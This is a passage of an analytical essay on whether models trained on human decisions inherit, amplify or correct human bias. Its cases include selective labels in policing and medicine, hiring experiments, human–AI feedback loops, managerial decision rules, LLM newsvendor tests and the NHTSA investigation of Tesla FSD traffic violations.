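Bias reversal depends on the expert using information that the data lack. If the log recorded the ring, the model could compare dull parts with dull parts and would find that 80 percent were faulty from either supplier. The reversal would disappear. (The model would still have no outcomes at all for parts that ring clearly.)

The outcome must also be measured without bias. If the technician shared the inspector's low opinion of B and recorded harmless marks as cracks, B's rate among flagged parts could rise with the bias instead of falling. The equivalent in policing would be officers who fabricate evidence against African Americans or ignore evidence against whites.

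Theorem 1 still holds when the expert's estimates of risk contain random error, provided the error is unrelated to the hidden information and has a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. It also assumes that the developers do not correct for the way the expert selected the cases. If they leave group membership out of the inputs, the result depends on whether other inputs reveal it. For example, removing the supplier's name changes nothing if only B stamps its parts with serial numbers and the model receives them as input.

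The other two theorems, 2 and 3, don't require the expert to know anything that is missing from the data. Theorem 2 also doesn't use outcomes, so errors in measuring them can't affect it.

Rambachan and Roth tested the pattern on records of New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites that ended in a search, since a search shows whether the person had contraband. They fitted a model on half of these stops to estimate the chance of finding contraband from the recorded details and the officer's stated reason for the stop.

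They then used this model to "undo" searches in the other half, treating anyone whose estimated chance fell below a threshold as if they had not been searched. They set different thresholds for the two groups and varied the gap so that African Americans made up 80 to 95 percent of the remaining searches, while the total number of searches stayed the same. Finally, they hid the officers' reasons, which stood in for $U$, and trained a model on each of the three labels.

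As the bias grew, the model trained on search outcomes put fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the models trained on the decision to search, or on outcomes with zeros filled in, put more there. So the pattern holds with real characteristics and a finite amount of data. But the researchers created the bias using the same threshold rule that the theory assumes, so the exercise can't show whether real officers' bias takes that form.

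### When testing decides who counts as ill

Developers of medical AI often fill in missing diagnoses with zeros, treating a patient with no recorded diagnosis as a patient without the disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, examined a model that predicts strokes from health records. Its strongest predictors included accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colonoscopy and sinusitis. None of these is an obvious cause of stroke, but all of them appear in the records of people who go to the doctor. A stroke, too, usually gets into the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor tests for it.

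Suppose two groups of patients both have a 4 percent risk of stroke, but doctors diagnose nine in ten strokes in the first group, whose members visit often, and half of those in the second. The records then show rates of 3.6 and 2 percent, and a model trained on them rates the first group as nearly twice as risky. If a hospital uses those scores to decide who gets a brain scan, the people who already received more attention will get still more. Mullainathan and Obermeyer warn that models can magnify existing errors in this way, and that the inputs have the same problem as the outcomes, because a past diagnosis also depends on somebody having looked for the disease.

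*Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) also raises a difficulty for the threshold rule. It found that doctors test some patients for heart attack unnecessarily and fail to test others who need it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to striking signs such as chest pain. Rambachan and Roth's basic model assumes that an expert ranks the cases within a group correctly and errs only in where she sets the threshold. A misplaced threshold can cause too many tests or too few, but it can't easily cause both. Rambachan and Roth say that other kinds of bias, such as stereotyping, may lead to different conclusions.

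### When noise corrects a bias

If an expert's bias is perfectly consistent, she always rejects some kinds of cases, and the data contain no outcomes for them. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that random error can fill this gap. When the expert's mood or the weather leads her to accept a case she would usually reject, her decision acts as a small accidental experiment that adds the missing kind of outcome to the data.

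In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. One comes from group 1 and passes with probability $p_1$. The other comes from group 0 and passes with the lower probability $p_0$. The recruiter is biased towards group 0 and picks the group 1 candidate only a fraction $q$ of the time, at most half. The log shows who got an offer but not who had an interview, so a candidate nobody interviewed looks the same as one who failed. The recorded success rates are $q\,p_1$ for group 1 and $(1-q)\,p_0$ for group 0. A model that always picks the group with the higher rate picks group 1 when

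$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}.$$

If group 1 candidates pass 60 percent of the time and group 0 candidates 20 percent, the threshold is reached when the recruiter picks group 1 in 25 percent of cases. If the recruiter picks group 1 in 30 percent of cases, successful group 1 picks make up 18 percent of the record and successful group 0 picks 14 percent. The model then picks group 1 every time, and the share of interviews that end in an offer rises from 32 to 60 percent. If the recruiter picks group 1 in only 20 percent of cases, those figures are 12 and 16 percent. The model then picks group 0 every time, and the share of offers falls from 28 to 20 percent because the model no longer makes the recruiter's occasional group 1 picks, which succeeded more often.

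Because of the majority effect, a model trained on the recruiter's decisions alone would favor group 1 only if she picked group 1 more than half the time. Adding outcomes to the training data lowers that threshold, and a bigger difference in quality between the groups lowers it further. If group 0 candidates passed only 5 percent of the time, the model would favor group 1 even if that group got only 8 percent of the interviews.

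This is compatible with Theorem 3, even though the recruiter's log also contains zeros for everyone she passed over, because the two results concern different comparisons. Rambachan and Roth compare the model with one trained on a less biased expert, whereas Cowgill compares it with the expert herself. Group 1's recorded rate falls as the recruiter's bias grows, as Theorem 3 requires, but the model can still treat group 1 better than she did. Some bias remains in the scores even then. In the favourable case, group 1 is really three times as good as group 0, but the log makes it look only about 1.3 times as good.

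Cowgill concludes that experts' records may be poor training data if experts are more consistent than beginners but also more biased, as some research suggests. A close fit to past records isn't reassuring either, because in his theoretical model an algorithm fits best when the records contain little noise, which is also when it is most likely to have copied the bias.

The argument assumes that the recruiter's lapses are unrelated to how good the candidates are. Bias reversal relies on the opposite assumption, that experts act on hidden information that predicts the outcome. Logged decisions that nobody can explain could come from lapses or from hidden information, and it is hard to tell which from the log alone.

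Cowgill tested the idea at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications and counted an application as successful if it led to an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications and estimated that around 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically received an interview, and the other half went to human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

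Candidates whom the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected passed their interviews 37 percent of the time. Cowgill reports that they were 14 percent more likely to pass than candidates whom both would have chosen, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came from people recruiters tend to overlook, such as those without a referral, an elite degree or previous experience.

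This is decent evidence that a model trained on biased records can outperform the people who produced them, but the evidence that noise was the reason is weaker. Cowgill says the gains came from candidates whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but his March 2020 draft leaves the section on the role of noise blank, and Cowgill (2023) still listed the study as a working paper. Job offers also partly reflect opinion, since the company's employees conducted the interviews. In the example above, if interviewers wrongly failed more than two-thirds of the group 1 candidates who deserved to pass, no amount of noise in the recruiter's choices would let the model correct the bias.

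### When noise amplifies a bias

Noise has a different effect when the labels are decisions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed each of 50 people 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

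The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65 percent of them as more sad. To find out why the bias toward "more sad" had grown, they retrained the network on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Tilt in the labels | Tilt in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers, with 3 percent switched to "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
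| People's answers, 63 percent of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 3 points | 50 points |

The majority effect explains this pattern. A 3-point tilt toward "sad" changes which answer is more common only for sets on which people's answers are split almost evenly. When the labels are random, every set is split this way, so the network called all of them sad.

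In Cowgill's model, noise helps because each lapse produces an interview result that would not otherwise exist. A second guess about a set of faces adds no new fact, so here noise only makes it easier for a small bias to decide the vote. An accuracy check might not reveal the bias, since the network trained on people's answers was right 66 percent of the time, slightly more often than the people were.

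Glickman and Sharot then passed the bias back to humans. Another 50 people first judged faces without the network and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer 33 percent of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's drifted toward "more sad", from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

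The bias did not grow when people took the network's place. A group that had studied the original participants' answers was about as biased as those participants, and people who then saw this group's answers did not become more biased. When another person disagreed with them, they changed their answer only 11 percent of the time. Part of the difference came from the label. When the researchers presented the network as another person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55 percent in the last block. It reached about the same level when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

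In another experiment in the series, people estimated what percentage of a field of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by 2 points, while an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15 points to 13.5. The two effects were about equally strong, though people believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. In a different experiment, people viewed pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Afterwards, they picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38 percent of trials, up from 32 percent.

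So people can learn a model's bias in addition to following its advice. However, the tasks were short, online and low-stakes, and the researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

### Retraining on decisions the model has shaped

A company that regularly updates its model may train the new version on answers from people whom the old version influenced. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network in this way.

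In the polished-shaft example, glare from the lamp leads inspectors to reject a good shaft with a 0.08 mm scratch 60 percent of the time. A model trained on their verdicts rejects it every time. If inspectors see the model's verdict on screen and give way in a third of the cases where they would have disagreed, roughly the rate in the face experiment, they pass about 27 of every 100 such shafts instead of 40. The logged rejection rate, which here equals the inspectors' rate of agreement with the model, rises from 60 to 73 percent only because more good shafts are scrapped.

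Now the plant replaces the lamp and the glare disappears. On their own, the inspectors would reject only 30 percent of these shafts, and a model retrained on their verdicts would pass them all. But the inspectors still see the old model's verdict on the screen, and they defer to it on a third of the 70 shafts in every 100 that they would have passed. This brings rejections to about 53 in 100. Because most of the verdicts are still rejections, the retrained model keeps scrapping good shafts even though the glare that caused the original mistake is gone.

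In this example, the error persists if inspectors defer more than about 29 percent of the time. The screeners in Cowgill's study probably deferred much more often. Among candidates who had not withdrawn, screeners agreed with the algorithm on 60 percent when they did not know its choice and 85 percent when they did. This suggests that about five in eight of those who would have disagreed deferred to it. Nobody had told the screeners how the algorithm worked or how well it performed.

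Training on outcomes doesn't necessarily break the loop, because the model may now decide which outcomes get recorded. For example, the castings model that treats unflagged parts as sound estimates fault rates of 8 percent for supplier A and 9 percent for supplier B. The plant can afford to cut open only one supplier's parts, so it chooses B's. In the next shipment of 1,000 parts from each supplier, the technician finds all 100 of B's faulty parts and none of A's. If the developers retrain on that shipment, the model estimates 10 percent for B and zero for A. The estimated gap between two equally good suppliers grows from one percentage point to ten, and all of A's faulty parts go into production.

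The model trained only on flagged parts is more likely to recover. It rates A at 80 percent, so the plant cuts open A's next 1,000 parts and finds 100 faults. Adding these results to the old data lowers A's estimated rate to about 16 percent. B, still at 45 percent, now looks riskier, so the plant tests B's parts next, and B's estimated rate falls too. Here, overestimating the risk leads to the tests that correct the estimate. An underestimate can persist indefinitely because nobody checks a supplier that looks safe, just as nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

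Before the plant had a model, the inspector's lapses offered some protection, since on a bad day she might flag a few parts from A that sounded clear. Cowgill points out that an algorithm, by making decisions consistent, may remove the variation that allowed it to learn. The plant could restore some of that variation by cutting open a few of A's parts at random.

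## What has happened in production and inventory management?

Researchers fitted models to production managers' decisions decades before anyone trained a neural network on an inspector's judgments. The best-known example is Bowman's theory of managerial coefficients, published in 1963. A factory's managers must decide each month how much to make and how many people to employ. Bowman proposed rules for both decisions and estimated the coefficients from managers' past decisions rather than from a model of costs.

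For a paint plant, such a rule might be

$$P_t = 200 + 0.5\,F_t + 0.4\,P_{t-1} - 0.2\,I_{t-1},$$

where $P_t$ is this month's production in tins, $F_t$ is the sales forecast, $P_{t-1}$ is last month's production and $I_{t-1}$ is the stock left over. The manager never wrote this down. A regression on her old decisions finds that she follows about half of any change in the forecast, dislikes moving far from last month's output, and makes a bit less when the warehouse is full.

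This approach is attractive because nobody has to estimate the cost of a lost customer or a layoff, which the manager already weighs in her decisions. But the coefficients also include her biases. If sales hold steady at 1,000 tins a month, this rule keeps 500 tins in stock. If 300 would be enough, the constant should be 160 instead of 200, but measuring how well the rule fits her decisions won't reveal that error.

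According to *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, Bowman assumed that a manager's decisions are good on average but may vary a great deal around that average. If so, the manager's average decision is the one to copy.

The company cases gave Bowman some support. According to Armstrong, he examined makers of ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint, and the fitted rules would have improved on the managers' actual decisions in three of the four cases. As with the newsvendor and her clone, this comparison can show how much inconsistency hurt the decisions, but not how much bias did.

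An older case from farming shows experts sharing an error. Armstrong describes a 1917 study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of seed corn, at a time when such ratings were used to predict crop size. The experts largely agreed, and a model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's ratings correlated only weakly with the actual yield, a standard that the experts' agreement could not influence. The experts were giving too much weight to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so we can't say whether the model did better or worse than they did.

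### When the average rule wins and when it loses

Kunreuther (1969) tested Bowman's assumption at an electronics firm by comparing a rule based on average past behaviour with the firm's initial production plans and, separately, with its later revisions. The rule did considerably better than the initial plans, which the manager made with little information about future sales, but clearly worse than the revisions, which the manager made once there were reliable signs of what specific items would sell.

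A made-up example shows why both results make sense. Suppose an item's monthly sales average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 200. The manager's initial plans, made without any news about the month, vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. Her typical error (the root mean square) is $\sqrt{200^2 + 100^2}$, or about 224 units, while a rule that always plans for 1,000 has an error of 200. Once customers start confirming orders, she can predict the month's sales to within about 100 units, while the rule's error is still 200.

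Armstrong reports only the favourable half of this. He says Kunreuther's model had just two variables, was based partly on questioning people directly, and would have let the firm carry 25 percent less inventory while improving service. Inventory and service are good measures because neither depends on the manager's opinion of her own plans. But these improvements don't show that the rule was unbiased. Steadier plans need less safety stock, so much of the saving could have come from removing the manager's inconsistency.

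Armstrong also discusses what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cues, which are facts outside the model that plainly change the answer, such as a racehorse's broken leg. He writes that no researchers had found them to be a serious problem. Kunreuther's revisions look like a response to milder and much more common cues of this kind, and in that case the manager did better than the model.

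Laboratory tests have given Bowman more support. In a 1974 experiment by Moskowitz, which Armstrong summarises, 86 managers set production and workforce levels in a simulated factory, one period and three periods ahead, with forecasts of low, medium or high error. Models of the managers made better decisions at both horizons and all three levels of error, and not one manager beat his own model. But in a simulation the manager and the model have the same information, so the manager lacks the advantage that Kunreuther's manager had when she revised her plans.

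Moskowitz and Miller (1975), in *Information and Decision Systems for Production Planning*, compared three ways of scheduling production: intuition, regression rules fitted to past intuition, and mathematical optimisation. They first checked that each regression described its manager, partly by testing whether it could predict the manager's decisions. The results supported Bowman's hypotheses. Optimisation is useful here because it gives a reference point that doesn't come from the managers. But it is only as good as its forecast, which is one reason Moskowitz and Miller varied the forecast error.

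In *Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment*, Remus (1978) moved the test to a competitive business game. Fitted rules described the players well. Both erratic and biased decisions varied linearly with a player's rank in the game. This fits poorly with the strong form of Bowman's assumption, in which only the erratic part matters. Rank also can't show the effect of a mistake that every player made, because the mistake would not move anyone up or down.

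I think this literature supports only the narrow claim that averaging a manager's decisions usually helps when the record contains everything she knew. It doesn't settle the broader case for or against managers. *Environmental Structure and Programmed Decision Effectiveness* set up four hypothetical companies that differed in their planning activities and in how relevant the available information was, and these differences affected which intuitive rules people formed. A rule fitted in one plant may therefore reproduce habits that suited that plant's information but make little sense in another.

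Fitting a rule to people's decisions can also expose the mistakes it copies. Armstrong cites a 1995 inventory simulation by Diehl and Sterman, who modelled people's decisions and found that they ignored important information about supply already on its way. Suppose deliveries take three weeks and a burst pipe leaves a warehouse 90 units short. A manager who looks only at the shelves orders 90 extra units three weeks in a row, because nothing has arrived yet. Stock eventually peaks at 180 units above target. She then orders too little for a while, so her average order over a long period can be right. A clone fitted to her orders makes the same swings, but if the engineer includes goods in transit as an input, the regression gives it a weight near zero, a clear sign that she is ignoring it.

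Bowman's method is still used as a teaching example. eCampusOntario's *The Management Coefficient Model*, part of an open textbook, presents it as a hybrid of regression and judgement, in which managers may adjust the parameters for recent developments that the historical data don't reflect. Such adjustments would let managers use the kind of knowledge behind Kunreuther's revisions, but would also reintroduce their inconsistency.

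### Controllers built from operators' rules

Engineers in process control used a different method to capture operators' know-how. Around 1980, they began to run cement kilns with fuzzy controllers, which turn an operator's rules of thumb into settings. A kiln is hard to describe with equations, but an experienced operator can explain that she adds some coal if the kiln is a little cool and reduces it if oxygen is low.

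The controller treats "a little cool" as a matter of degree. Say the current temperature fits that description to degree 0.7, and the oxygen reading fits "low" to degree 0.3. The first rule calls for 2 percent more coal and the second for 1 percent less. One simple way to combine them is a weighted average, $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1$, which raises the coal by 1.1 percent.

This differs from behavioural cloning because the rules record what operators say they do. An operator's slips and the habits she is unaware of never enter the controller, but her beliefs do, including the mistaken ones. A 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, also covered in Armstrong's review, suggests that the choice between asking people for their rules and fitting a model to their judgements can matter less than one might expect. Six people learned to judge the "worth" of 180 ellipses from their size, shape and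 colour. Their judgements correlated .84 with the true values, while models fitted to the judgements and models built from the weights people said they used both reached .89. But these people had been given the correct answer after every trial for eleven days, and a kiln operator gets no comparable feedback.

Suppose operators run a cement kiln hotter than necessary because they get complaints about underburned cement but not about wasted coal. A controller that followed their rules would do the same, more consistently, and comparing its settings with theirs wouldn't reveal the error because the two would closely match. To find it, the plant would have to measure the unreacted lime in the product, which shows how thoroughly the cement was burned, and compare that with the fuel consumed. Even then, some of the extra heat might be a reasonable safety margin, so the plant would also have to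 decide how much underburned cement it is willing to risk.

### Language models as newsvendors

People can ask a language model how much stock to buy without first giving it a log of a particular manager's orders. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B this question, using the same high-margin and low-margin products as in the earlier newsvendor example. Each condition ran for 15 rounds. After every round, the researchers told the model the actual demand and its profit, and the model then ordered again and explained its reasoning. They repeated each condition ten times with different demand sequences and varied which margin came first.

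They looked for five biases known from experiments on people:

- ordering too little at a high margin and too much at a low one;
- continuing to do so when every possible order makes a profit;
- letting the first margin encountered influence later orders;
- chasing the latest demand figure;
- learning too little from feedback.

The first experiment gave no formula. The table shows average orders when demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The figures for people come from Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment. Each profit is what a constant order of that size would earn, calculated as before.

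| | Order, high margin | Expected profit | Order, low margin | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,012 | 75 | 112 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |

At the high margin, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did about as well as people. At the low margin, all three models ordered so much that they would lose money on average, as happens with any constant order above 150.

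If people start at average demand and adjust too little, their low-margin orders should fall between the best order of 75 and the average demand of 150. All three models ordered more than 150, so they had moved away from the best order. They also barely responded to cost. When the cost tripled, GPT-4 ordered only 7 fewer units and LLaMA-8B ordered 11 more.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4's low-margin error was 70 percent larger than people's (100 units against 59). This comparison may be unfair. The models' averages combine both orders of presentation, but the researchers' scores for how far each group adjusted imply that the human average of 134 comes only from people who saw the high margin first. The same scores imply that people who started with the low margin ordered about 170 units on average, almost the same as GPT-4's 172 in that condition. Unless the published scores contain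 a mistake, GPT-4 amplified the human bias in one order of presentation and roughly matched it in the other.

The researchers also tried bell-shaped and skewed demand, and some of the errors nearly vanished. GPT-4 averaged 181 when the best high-margin order was 184, and 168 when it was 165. This may not reflect skill, because GPT-4 also ordered 182 when the best order was 225. The best orders under the new demand patterns may simply have been close to a number that GPT-4 tended to give anyway.

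### Chasing demand

To measure demand-chasing, Liu and colleagues checked whether each new order moved towards the previous round's demand, moved away from it or stayed the same. They grouped rounds by how far the last order had been from demand. After the largest misses, with uniformly distributed demand and the low margin first, GPT-4o moved towards demand every time, GPT-4 86 percent of the time and people 17 percent of the time. With the high margin first, the figures were 83 percent for GPT-4o, 93 percent for GPT-4 and 38 percent for people.

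Part of this gap arises because people often left their order unchanged. In the low-margin-first condition, they kept the same order in 72 percent of rounds after their largest misses. When they did change it, 58 percent of the changes went towards demand, but about 57 percent would do so without any chasing, if a model ignored demand and picked 160 or 200 at random each week. Such a model can only move down from 200, and demand was below 200 two-thirds of the time, while it can only move up from 160, and demand was above 160 almost half the time.

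GPT-4o's 100 percent is far above that, so the model was probably chasing demand. But after the smallest misses, with the high margin first, it moved away from demand 83 percent of the time. LLaMA-8B was erratic throughout. The researchers ran all the models at a temperature of 1, so small changes from round to round were to be expected. People tend to repeat an order, a habit the models did not copy.

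The evidence that presentation order has an effect is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 moved its orders towards demand in 77.5 percent of early high-margin rounds and still did so in 80 percent of early rounds after the margin fell. They read this as a lasting influence of the first condition, but a model that always chases demand would produce the same figures. The adjustment scores are more convincing, because they imply that GPT-4o ordered about 179 low-margin units when the high margin had come first and about 158 when it had not.

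Feedback did little to help. Over 15 rounds with uniform demand and no formula, GPT-4's error grew slightly at both margins. GPT-4o's error changed very little, and its orders were still far from the best order.

### What the formula changed

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues included the formula for the best order in the prompt, which should have fixed any errors that came from not knowing how to solve the problem. They report that GPT-4o followed the formula almost perfectly, while GPT-4 often calculated an answer and then adjusted it, and LLaMA-8B got the calculation wrong. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 but that it would order 210 "to mitigate surplus risk". Liu and colleagues place this example in the low-margin condition, where the right answer is 75, so either the label is wrong or GPT-4 had made a bigger mistake before adjusting.

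The published measures for this experiment are mostly trends, such as the change in error per round. GPT-4's low-margin error grew by about 1.2 units a round. A flat trend is weak evidence of accuracy, since GPT-4o's trends were also nearly flat in the first experiment, when it was 49 and 94 units off.

Liu and colleagues report average orders for a third experiment, which kept the formula but raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 so that every order in that range would make a profit. That profit can be as small as 12, when 1,200 low-margin units are ordered and demand is 901. They call this a risk-neutral setting, though an unsold unit still costs money and the size of the profit still varies.

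| | Order, high margin | Order, low margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 1,125 | 975 |
| GPT-4 | 1,112 | 980 |
| GPT-4o | 1,126 | 976 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1,002 | 1,001 |

GPT-4 hardly shows the bias in this experiment, although the researchers conclude that the bias persists. GPT-4's errors fell from 43 and 100 units in the first experiment to 13 and 5, over a demand range of the same width. Only LLaMA-8B still has a large error, and at the high margin it is larger than before. In one case LLaMA-8B used 0.25 where the formula required 0.75, an arithmetic mistake that doesn't need a psychological explanation. The researchers introduced the formula and the new demand range together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of removing the risk of a loss.

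Chen Zhi, one of the researchers, is more favourable about the formula in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, where he says it significantly improved performance. That seems to me the better reading of the numbers. A firm that can write down the formula should put it in the prompt or, better, have ordinary software do the calculation.

### Newer models and other biases

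The newsvendor problem is a narrow test, but Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases in operations management, using short scenarios that each required one decision. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 was more accurate on problems with objective solutions but showed stronger human-like biases on questions of preference.

Chen and Kirshner's pattern is hard to reconcile with what Liu and colleagues call the paradox of intelligence, their claim that the more sophisticated GPT-4 behaved most irrationally. The newsvendor problem has an objective solution, so GPT-4 should have done well if the pattern held. But without the formula, GPT-4 was the best of the three models at the high margin and the worst at the low one. Three models are too few to establish a relation between sophistication and bias. Preference questions are also a poor test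 for inherited errors, because a cautious answer may reflect a different goal rather than a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also cite a 2024 evaluation by Malberg and colleagues of 20 language models on 30 biases, in which every model showed a significant bias on at least one test. A model could easily meet that criterion by chance. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an unbiased model would fail at least one about 79 percent of the time.

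GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B are now old models. Chen Zhi told CUHK Business School that his team has since tested newer ones and that biases persist, though not always for the same reasons. Some newer models still abandon correct answers during their reasoning, but in different ways from GPT-4, and new kinds of error have appeared. He gives no model names or figures, so his account is a reason to test a current model before relying on it for inventory decisions, but it doesn't indicate how biased that model will be.

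### Did the models inherit these errors?

The models made the same kind of ordering error as people, but it doesn't follow that they learned it from people.

Randomness alone can produce the pattern. Suppose a model finds the best order 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks a number from 0 to 300 at random. Its orders average $0.4 \times 225 + 0.6 \times 150 = 180$ at the high margin and $0.4 \times 75 + 0.6 \times 150 = 120$ at the low one. Both averages fall between the best order and 150, which is the textbook human bias, even though the model has no human habits. Random guessing can't explain all the results, because it would never push the low-margin average above 150. Failing to use the cost information and chasing high demand figures might push it that high.

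Human text could still be responsible in several ways. Business writing is full of advice about balance, and Liu and colleagues found "balance" to be a dominant theme in the models' explanations. People who rated answers during training may have preferred cautious ones. The training data may also have included accounts of the newsvendor experiments, with the participants' mistakes and the correct solution. A written explanation is weak evidence for any of these, because a model can produce a plausible justification for an order it arrived at in some other way.

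The test from the first section would require retraining the model with the suspect human material removed or corrected, which is expensive for a large language model and which only its developer can do. A cheaper experiment would train otherwise identical copies of a small open model on ordering records with and without the human bias. If only the copies trained on biased records made the error, we would know that text can transmit it, though not that this is what happened to GPT-4. Researchers can also look for cases where the explanations imply different behaviour. The models mostly change their orders, unlike the people in these experiments, so at least that part of the models' behaviour is hard to attribute to copying them.

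Liu and colleagues favour a different cause. They argue that because the errors persisted despite the formula, they must come from the models' architecture rather than a lack of knowledge. They say the attention mechanism, which determines how much each part of the text influences the next word, gives too much weight to the earliest and latest information.

I don't think their experiments can show this. The three models differ in training data, size and later adjustment as well as in design, and no experiment varied the architecture while holding the rest fixed. None measured attention inside the models either. The biggest problem for the claim is that GPT-4o's orders were 94 units off without the formula but only one unit off with it in the third experiment, so its architecture did not prevent the right answer.

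## What has happened in driving, rail and air traffic control?

Human error can enter a model more directly in driving than in the newsvendor problem, because a car company can record what thousands of customers do at the same kind of junction. Many people roll through stop signs and drive a little over the limit, and a network trained on recordings of them could learn both habits. But a self-driving car can also break traffic laws for reasons unrelated to its training data, as in the best-known cases of rolling stops.

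### Rolling stops

In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because their driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, would roll through some stop signs. According to Tesla's Safety Recall Report 22V-037 (2022), the car did this only at all-way stops, and only when it was approaching at less than 5.6 miles per hour, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or below, and it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Engineers had deliberately written this behaviour into the software, and Tesla disabled it with an update. Human drivers have the same habit, but no model learned it from them, so it wasn't an inherited error.

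Two years later the same behaviour could have arisen differently. Tesla's release notes for FSD version 12, which began reaching customers in early 2024, describe a single neural network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In the biography *Elon Musk*, Isaacson (2023) reports that Tesla used clips of human driving only where the person had handled the situation well, according to Dhaval Shroff, one of its engineers. Graders scored the clips, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

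The graders determine whether this keeps rolling stops out. Suppose a company records 1,000 cars reaching a stop sign at an empty junction, and 150 stop while the other 850 cross the line at 4 miles per hour. A model trained to predict the speed at the line with a squared-error penalty learns the average, 3.4 miles per hour, while one that picks the more common action crosses at 4. Neither model ever stops the car, although the human drivers stopped 15 percent of the time.

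If the graders throw out every rolling stop, the model learns from the 150 full stops and the habit disappears. But they will do that only if they think a rolling stop is bad driving, and a passenger may give five stars to someone who rolls through an empty junction. Grading therefore leaves in the habits that graders share with the drivers.

### What the regulator has found

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Six of the red-light incidents ended in crashes. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely first. Several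 incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem.

This doesn't look much like a common driving habit. Plenty of people roll through stop signs, but few stop at a red light and then drive through it. Repeated failures at one junction suggest something about the place, such as an awkwardly positioned signal or an error in the map. A Houston driver's complaint, which Carrier Management (2025) quotes, was that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals". If so, the trouble began with what the car detected. (A separate investigation by NHTSA covers nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal, and also concerns what the system can detect.)

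We also can't tell from the type of violation whether the software learned it from human drivers. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars whose FSD software might drive straight on from a turn-only lane or enter a stop-sign junction without stopping fully. Those cars still used the older, largely hand-written planning code. The 2025 complaints also include driving straight on from turn-only lanes, so the same violation can occur with or without a network trained on human driving.

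By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla under the agency's crash-reporting order, and 4 media reports. Calculating a violation rate requires the miles driven with FSD engaged, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) also requests a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how the car classified the signal, whether that classification was correct, whether the map conflicted with it, and what the car planned to do.

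Those timelines could narrow down the cause. If the car classified a red light as green, the failure began with perception. If it classified the light correctly and still planned to go, the decision was at fault, and the training clips are worth searching for drivers who did the same. The two causes are harder to separate when a single network handles everything, because the traffic light shown on the driver's screen may not be the information that determined the car's movement.

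NHTSA asked about causes, software changes and the system's theory of operation, but neither the opening document nor the December request mentions imitation or asks about the human driving the system learned from. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. Tesla's statement addresses who is responsible for the car but doesn't explain why the car proceeded.

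Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. After a first extension into February, the company asked for more time (Electrek, 2026). An NHTSA memo (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its software changes, and a later memo, dated 20 March (NHTSA, 2026), gave it until 17 April to submit outstanding assessments of individual crashes. No public evidence links any of the violations in this investigation to imitation.

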